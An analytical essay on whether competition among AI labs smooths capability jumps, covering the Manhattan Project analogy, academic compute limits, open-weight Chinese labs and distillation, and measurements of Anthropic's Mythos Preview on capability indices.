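The Manhattan Project offers a partial test because it pursued two kinds of bomb at once, one using uranium and the other plutonium, with different factories and different ways of setting off the explosion. They were ready within weeks of each other. The plutonium bomb, which the project tested in July 1945, released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Two largely separate technical paths led to jumps of about the same size. The two efforts shared leadership and a budget, so they were not independent competitors, but separate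 ownership probably would not have made either explosion smaller.

By the early 1960s, the United States had a nuclear weapon with a yield of only 10 to 20 tons of TNT. It came after much larger ones because it still needed enough fissile material for a chain reaction, and it also needed a more sophisticated design. Smaller weapons were possible as intermediate steps, but they were no easier to build, so nobody could have built them first.

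The number of projects probably did affect when the first atomic bomb was built and how long the United States kept its lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American one, with the help of stolen designs. A second fully funded project during the war might have cut that lead to months, or produced a bomb sooner. Either way, the world would have gone from conventional explosives to nuclear ones in a single step.

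Christiano thought the atomic bomb looked less abrupt when measured by destruction per dollar, and it also looks less abrupt per raid. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers dropped incendiaries on Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people in one night, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's.

Customers pay for AI models well short of the frontier, and labs earn money from each intermediate version, so commercial AI has not so far resembled a nuclear bomb, which doesn't work below its critical mass. In that respect AI is more like processors and hard drives, where the evidence is fairly reassuring that a handful of competing firms can keep progress gradual. AI could still reach a threshold where capability jumps, for example when AI systems can do AI research without people. Sales of today's models would give little warning of that threshold, just as sales of conventional explosives gave no warning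 of the nuclear chain reaction.

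## What do universities and small research groups add?

Thousands of researchers at universities and in small groups look for better ways to train AI models. If large labs adopt their findings, the field is more competitive than a count of five labs suggests. Their contribution depends on how much they can learn from a small experiment about a model that needs a million times as much compute.

### How far behind the outsiders are

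Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which it picks mainly because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. Of the 95 models it lists for 2025, companies made 87, universities made one, and companies and universities together made five, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

University researchers still write most papers on large general-purpose AI models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined such papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the chips most people use to train AI models.

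Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics, mostly doctoral students, for *$100K or 100 Days*. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days or, at best, weeks, and 85% had no budget for renting more. They also measured how quickly such hardware can train models. Four A100s, older Nvidia chips that are each a little under a third as fast as an H100, would take 18 days to train a model with 1 billion parameters and 170 days to train one with 6.9 billion.

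Four A100s amount to about 1.25 H100-equivalents. If 10,000 academics each had that much, together they would have 0.7% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They also could not link their chips for a single training run.

The gap is also widening. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from three language-processing conferences. Among those that gave enough detail, the median hardware became about 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025, or 1.7 times a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. Public money has done little to narrow the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a center to run a national AI research resource. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent that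 much on compute and infrastructure about every eight hours.

Good ideas seem to be less concentrated than chips. Chen and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. However, citations mostly reflect what other researchers find useful, and a frontier lab may have no use for a highly cited paper.

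### Ideas that reached large models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It traces the origins of 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in the main training of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Seven of the 36 (19%) came from universities, a far larger share than universities' share of the models themselves. But two of those seven needed far more than a few GPUs, and the experiments for one of them used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

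AdamW, one of the seven, changed how nearly everyone trains language models. It is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training data. It corrected the way an earlier optimizer, Adam, kept parameters from growing too large. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg published it in November 2017, and a single H100 running at full speed could repeat all their experiments in about five hours. OpenAI used the correction in its first GPT model seven months after publication.

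FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo released in May 2022, speeds up the step in which a language model compares each word with the others. Standard programs wrote a large table of these comparisons to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention handles the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory. The experiments used about as much computing power as eight A100 chips provide. FlashAttention made training three times as fast for GPT-2, a small language model, and 15% faster than the existing record for another model. Meta used part of the method in its first LLaMA model nine months after the release.

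Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced a third method, direct preference optimization, in May 2023. Labs train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They usually did this by training a second model to predict those judgments, then using reinforcement learning to make the main model score well with it. Direct preference optimization removes the second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. On a summarization task with a 6-billion-parameter model, its summaries beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual approach, but its main advantage was simplicity. The French company Mistral adopted the method within seven months and Meta within eleven.

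Muon, another optimizer, came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible on eight H100s, not a university project. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a grid and balances the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared it with other optimizers on a model of 124 million parameters and reported that a model could learn as much from less data, an efficiency gain of more than 30%. The contest participant varunneal notes that within a year Chinese developers had used Muon for two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. DeepSeek later used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

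Large developers adopted all four methods within a year. But these are all methods that succeeded, and except in the case of OpenAI's first GPT, the adopters were companies that describe their methods publicly. A closed lab may have had something equivalent earlier, or may have privately tested the method and rejected it.

### Why small tests of Muon misled people

Developers could trust FlashAttention quickly because it computes the same result as the method it replaced. A short test shows whether it is faster, and developers don't need to check whether it makes a larger model learn less. A new optimizer changes what the model learns, so a good result on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

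*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and nine other optimizers with AdamW, tuning each carefully. Many earlier studies had claimed twofold speedups, often after comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In this comparison, the fastest optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that decline continued at the same rate for each doubling in size, the advantage would vanish at about 2.5 billion parameters.

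Larger tests suggest that it does not. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 billion and 8 billion were active at a time. Muon also kept improving when the model processed more data between updates, while AdamW did not. The largest of these runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Four A100s running at a realistic 40% of their top speed would need more than three years for one such run.

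Even outsiders with similar budgets can reach different conclusions. A second team tested many of the same optimizers and ranked two others above Muon. Wen and colleagues, whose own chips were equivalent to about twelve H100s, think this was largely because the second team mostly had one to eight H100s and so used smaller batches of data.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that progress in language models generally depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it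 by less than a factor of ten.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM at several sizes. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and it replaced the older LSTM as the basis of language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage, even when it is trained with a flawed rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Correcting that rule, as DeepMind did in its 2022 Chinchilla study, adds a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they included together add a factor of 2.6.

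The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. These figures rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. They also leave out better training data and everything invented after 2023. Still, the basic finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale appears in the experiments themselves.

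Suppose a new method is a quarter as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows slightly faster than that, according to Gundlach and colleagues' figures.

| Compute for one run | Efficiency relative to the old method | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1/16 | 34 minutes |
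| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1/4 | 2.3 days |
| 10²² FLOP | equal | 8 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 times | 64 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 times | 6,400 years |

A doctoral student who ran one test for two days would reasonably give up on the method. A more careful student would test it at several sizes and see the gap closing, but would then have to persuade a lab to trust that trend over six more orders of magnitude. Experience with Muon shows that such trends can be badly misleading.

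This matters for jumps as well as for efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs take almost six years to go from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab that switches to the new method at 10²² gains nothing at first, then gains the sixteenfold improvement gradually over those six years. If every lab overlooks the method until 10²⁶, the first to switch gains the full improvement at once, which is equivalent to 1.7 years of growth in compute. Smooth progress therefore requires someone to notice the method around the scale where it breaks even. In this example that scale is 10²² FLOP, which is already more compute than most academics can get.

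Neither of the two big innovations, the Transformer and Chinchilla, came from a university, but a university group could have invented the Transformer. Google's experiments for the Transformer paper would take less than a day on four A100s, while the Chinchilla experiments would take almost seven years on the same hardware. A university group could have shown that the Transformer worked without being able to show how much it would be worth to a frontier lab.

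### Frontier labs share less than they used to

Researchers outside the labs publish their methods, but they learn less and less from the labs. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open training code as without any. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open for four, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

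This makes outside research less useful. Academics may spend months on a problem that a lab has already solved, or improve a method that the labs have abandoned. They can still study small models and efficient methods, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge what a lab reports about its largest models. Open-weight companies partly make up for this when they describe how they trained their models.

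Secrecy can also widen leads. Suppose every lab normally gains 12 points a year on an index of AI ability, half from published methods and half from its own secret ones. A lab whose own research fails for a year still gains 6 points and falls 6 behind. If nobody published anything, it would fall 12 behind.

### Many people searching, few able to test

Universities and small research groups help most by trying unpopular ideas that a handful of labs would probably all neglect. If each of five labs independently has a 1% chance of trying an idea, there is a 95% chance that none of them does. Hao and colleagues counted 611 academic institutions that had published on large models. If each of those also independently has a 1% chance, the chance that nobody tries the idea falls to 0.2%.

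The real chance is higher, because academics follow fashions too. Allen and Taufer worry that universities will focus their hiring and investment on a few national priorities that attract funding. In fiscal year 2025, the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants, even though its total budget held steady.

A more basic problem is that most of these institutions have similar hardware. If a method looks bad on four GPUs, hundreds of groups could try it and all reject it for the same reason. Having many groups therefore helps find ideas that work at small scale, but it helps much less with ideas that work only at larger scale.

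Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for the initial experiments behind half of the 36 innovations he studied. But the amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of 2.1 each year, faster than the hardware available to academics. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. These estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the total compute needed is higher.

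AI agents may make small groups more productive without removing this limit. The startup Prime Intellect had agents work on the contest that produced Muon. The agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed people's published records to keep improving.

A frontier lab can run tests that are too large for outside researchers. With the compute for one 10²⁶ FLOP run, it could try a hundred outside ideas at 10²⁴ FLOP each, which is large enough to show that the method in the table is four times better than the old one. All five labs can read the published ideas, so if one lab overlooks a good one, another can still use it. If all five overlook it, no university can run a test large enough to show that it is good.

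## Do open-weight labs act as rivals or as copiers?

The companies that release open-weight models have far more chips than any university and far fewer than the five frontier labs. In late 2026 the most important ones are the Chinese companies Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models.

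Western companies release open-weight models too. Amazon has one called Ergo, and Google and OpenAI release open models that are much weaker than their best. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored nine points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. A model like that doesn't add a competitor, because the lab that made it is already counted as one.

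If the Chinese companies look for improvements independently, the field has about ten serious competitors rather than five. If they mostly copy the leaders, they can still keep leads short, but they can do little to prevent large jumps in frontier capability.

### How many months they trail the frontier

The newest measurement, from December 3, 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

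Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months.

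The gap in points also suggests that open-weight models lag the frontier by more than four months. According to Epoch AI, they trailed by eight points on average, and the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by roughly eight points.

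Other tests put the lag of open-weight models at roughly four to eight months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, which rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, though open-weight models were improving faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

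How Kimi K3 compares with its rivals depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But by scaling01's count, of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12.

The shorter estimates are probably too short. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and open-weight labs seem to do more of this. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Old benchmarks can also hide a gap, because once most models score near the maximum, a follower can score about the same as a leader that has moved on to harder tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,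 2026) warns against judging every generation of models by a single set of tests, because each test reflects what people cared about when they wrote it.

The comparisons also leave out models that the leaders have not released. If a leading lab uses a model internally for three months before selling it, the follower's real lag is three months longer than the public one. Allowing for all this, open-weight labs seem to be roughly four to eight months behind the best public models, plus however long the leaders hold their models back.

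### What followers spend on research

A follower that copies what already works can skip many experiments. Suppose a leader tests ten ideas at $40 million each, finds one that works, and spends $100 million on a final training run. The final run is 20% of its $500 million total. A follower that knows which idea worked can test only that one and then do its own $100 million run. It spends $140 million, $360 million less than the leader, and the final run is 71% of the total. A high share of spending on final runs is therefore a possible sign of copying.

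Denain and Wu (2026) could check this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute needed to train each released model. The last column below shows what remains of the research spending after subtracting that cost.

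| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. Even the MiniMax result is uncertain, because much of the company's training compute went to a family of video models, and excluding them lowers its share to about 12%. That figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not subtract the experiments behind the video models. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and wide error bars.

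Z.ai spent about seven dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final training runs. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which a company waits for a recipe and then runs it. But the other computing includes generating training data and training models that were never released, and some of the experiments probably repeated what the leaders already knew.

The absolute amounts are better evidence of how much independent search the labs did. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $300 million on everything except final runs, a fifteenth of what OpenAI spent. They may each have tried many ideas, but only at a small scale, and some improvements show up only in large runs.

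Followers also use less compute on the final training run. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored about two points below GPT-5, which was then almost six months old. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some of that saving comes from general progress in training methods, which lets every lab, including OpenAI, reach last year's performance with less compute.

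### Published methods, distillation and invention

Moonshot's use of Muon, a training method that came out of a public contest in late 2024, is an example of catching up through published work. In early 2025, the company reported that Muon needed two changes to work well on larger models, one to keep the parameters from growing too large and one to adjust the size of each update. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released that July, Moonshot added a third change to stop certain internal values from growing out of control during training. A follower that adapts a published method to a new scale is doing its own research, even if the original idea came from elsewhere.

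Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. It gives a follower much more direct help, because the leader has already done the difficult part of working out how to get good answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how companies have since automated this process.

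MiniMax is the clearest case of a follower closely tracking a leader this way. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic noticed while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

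The volumes grew after that. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as copied. The counts also don't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

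Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and still requires advanced chips, which favors the second view, as does Moonshot's work on Muon. But nobody outside the companies can say how large each factor is.

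Open-weight labs also invent methods that better-funded labs then use. In June 2025, for example, MiniMax published CISPO, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem and training makes the words of the better answers more likely. The model changes during training, so the answers soon come from a slightly outdated version. To correct for this, developers weight each word by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the outdated one was. Common methods ignored a word once its weight went outside a set range. MiniMax found that these methods were discarding rare but important words, such as "however" and "wait", that a model writes when it starts to reconsider its answer. CISPO caps the weight instead, so the model still trains on these words.

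Four months later, researchers at Meta and several universities published a comparison of reinforcement learning methods, which took more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and chose CISPO for their recommended recipe. Capping such weights was an old idea in reinforcement learning, so MiniMax's contribution was partly to see where it would help. The labs with better models than Meta's keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted CISPO, rejected it or already had something better.

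### What followers do to jumps and leads

Christiano's argument requires somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds the better one, but a company that learns from the better AI builds its slightly worse one afterward.

Suppose again that the frontier stands at 100 on an index and normally rises by a point a month, and that an open-weight lab is four months behind, at 96. The leader then releases a model that scores 113, and the follower distills it and reaches 113 four months later. The frontier has still jumped by a year's worth of progress, as it would have without the follower. The follower has only made the lead shorter than it might have been. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made a similar point when they warned that relying too heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

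An open-weight lab that does its own research can help more than one that only copies, but its lag limits how much. If the frontier is at 100 and the lab is at 96, a discovery worth three points brings the lab to 99 and the frontier doesn't move. The lab's own model moves the frontier only if the discovery is worth more than four points. On the ECI, open-weight models trailed by eight points in early 2026, so the discovery would have to be worth more than half a year of frontier progress.

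Publishing the discovery avoids this problem. If the leader adds the three-point improvement to its own model, the frontier rises to 103, and a later jump may be smaller as a result. The papers of open-weight labs may therefore do more than their models to smooth progress. The labs have reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers and customers, but they are not obliged to.

Followers also affect how long a leader can wait. Once a model is on sale, a lab whose rivals can match it within half a year has to start on the next one promptly. How long the lab can hold back a finished model depends on how its followers learn. A rival doing its own research keeps getting closer while the leader waits, but a distiller cannot start until it has access to the model. Anthropic found no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Distillation therefore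 gives a leader a reason to keep its best model private, which can make the next public release a bigger step.

Cheap copies could make it unprofitable to build a partial version. In the earlier example, a system cost $10 billion and earned $3 billion a month for six months, for a profit of $8 billion. If an open-weight copy ends those earnings after three months, the system earns $9 billion and its developer loses $1 billion, so nobody builds it for profit and frontier capability makes a larger jump later.

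This has not happened so far. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers and cost 40% less, according to Axios, yet Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly that quarter. Many customers evidently pay extra for the best model or for a supplier they already use. The leaders' profits from each advance would be more vulnerable if open-weight labs caught up within a few weeks.

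### What could widen the lag

The US government and the American labs have both recently made it harder to follow the American labs. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, now requires a license when such a data center supplies companies from China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Cornelißen (2026) gives this threshold in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* and also reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

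For a modern training run, 750 H100s is very little. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro required about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 750 H100s just over a year at 40% of their top speed.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

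Longer gaps between releases increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. If a model is three months behind when it comes out and its successor comes six months later, it is nine months behind by then, for an average lag of six months. With a year between releases, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Another company can reduce the average lag by releasing a model equally close to the frontier halfway through the year, but that helps less if the same rule delays both companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

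Measures against distillation are already having some effect. Anthropic now blocks requests that look like part of a distillation campaign, makes some suspicious users prove their identity, and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. One of Reuters' sources said such safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's delay.

But a follower needs only one good model to copy. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites the same Reuters reporting that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to use. According to Anthropic, Z.ai similarly gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable and switched to another American lab's top model. Having several frontier labs makes it easier for followers to keep up, since they can copy whichever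 leading model is least protected.

Chinese chips can replace only part of what the followers may lose. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip at the time had about 80% of the computing power of an H100, so that was at most 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than an eighth of what OpenAI alone added in 2025. Huawei has expanded since then, but so have its competitors. Broadcom delivered about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei now made five times as many chips as Kessler's upper limit, it would need two and a half years to match that quarter's deliveries.

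Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed, because it has partly opened its own data center with Chinese chips.

Chip shortages may also push open-weight labs to do more research of their own. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model perform as well as those with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. A lab with plenty of chips has less reason to look for such a design, so an open-weight lab may be ahead in this line of research. If the design works as well as Z.ai says and the frontier labs can reproduce it, they could apply it to much larger models than Z.ai has the chips to train.

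## What has happened when one frontier lab pulled ahead?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave access only to selected companies because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. By Anthropic's own measurements, the model was several months ahead of the trend set by its earlier models. This is the best-documented case of a frontier lab seeming to pull ahead, because Anthropic published its method and outsiders debated the results.

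### How the index works

Most of that argument relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index or Anthropic's version of it. Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy to measure models' progress, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. It works out how much harder one benchmark is than another by comparing the scores of models that have taken several of them.

The method comes from educational testing. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), which is 50% when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

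Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one with the same slope. Model B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. B's odds of success on the hard benchmark are nine times A's (1 to 1 versus 1 to 9). The formula predicts that B's odds on the easy benchmark would also be nine times A's, which means a score of 90%. In this way, the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they share no benchmark.

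The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Converting a gain into months of recent progress partly avoids this problem, because the recent gains were on nearly the same part of the scale.

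### Five months ahead, or eight months in two?

Anthropic fitted its version to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on February 5, Anthropic's best models had improved by a steady 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

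Another reading of the same data is that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two. In a second calculation in the Mythos Preview system card (the report a lab publishes about a new model), Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compared the slopes. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart, and two months at the new pace equals 8.6 months at the old one.

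Two of those 8.6 months would have passed anyway, which leaves a jump of 6.6 months. The second line also depends almost entirely on two models, so a small error in either score changes its slope a lot. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the pace increased only 1.9-fold. The distance above the old trend is a better measure of a jump because it depends less on where one puts the break.

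Even the five-month figure is uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. In June, Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 2.7 points below its best estimate to 3.9 above. If the same interval applies to the 5.8-point gap, the model was about three to nine months ahead.

### One company's jump was larger than the industry's

A jump in Anthropic's models isn't necessarily a jump in the frontier, because another lab may already have been ahead. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic had not led the public index since 2024.

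*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, used published benchmark results to estimate what Mythos Preview would have scored on the public index. With Epoch AI's benchmarks, the estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend for all labs. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from one month behind the trend to 3.7 months ahead for the first estimate and from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead for the second.

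If Anthropic had been the only frontier lab, the frontier would have jumped by about five months of progress in April. It moved by only one or two months because OpenAI had already made most of that progress with its own models. This is a rare direct observation of competition smoothing out a jump in capability.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks it is fairer to compare Claude models only with each other. He argues that the index understated the real ability of earlier Claude models and that Mythos Preview probably has the same weaknesses, so a narrow lead over OpenAI on the index would understate its real lead. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) provides some support for this. But the two most recent Opus models at the time scored within a point of their general level on math, and a point is worth less than a month of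 progress, so the weakness in math is too small to turn a lead of one or two months into a lead of five.

*How good is Mythos?* also points out that it dated Mythos Preview from its announcement but every other model from its general release. Anthropic did not release a model of this class to the public until June 9, when Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 161. The trend had risen by more than two points since April, so a model that would have been a month or two ahead of it in April was roughly on it in June. People who could use only public models therefore saw no jump in general ability.

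### The jump in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the jump was larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index, which mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw once someone has found it. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from late April, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

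*How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Much of the disagreement is due to which tests were available in May. The analysis cited as its best evidence against a large jump a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks both scores were close to the highest achievable, because some of the benchmark's problems are badly specified. The two models were much further apart on harder tests released later.

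Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. That version completed the whole exercise on the institute's hardest simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months includes this later evidence, so it deserves more weight than the earlier one.

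Tests with a pass mark can make a jump look larger than it was. On an easier simulated network, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Opus 4.6 had completed 28 in its best attempt, which counted as a failure. Scott Alexander made the same point about Mythos Preview's hacking skills in general, noting that the best score on one security benchmark had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. thezvi accepts that choosing such a test can make steady progress look sudden, but replies that the pass mark is sometimes what matters in practice. For example, an attack that completes only 28 of 32 steps may do no harm.

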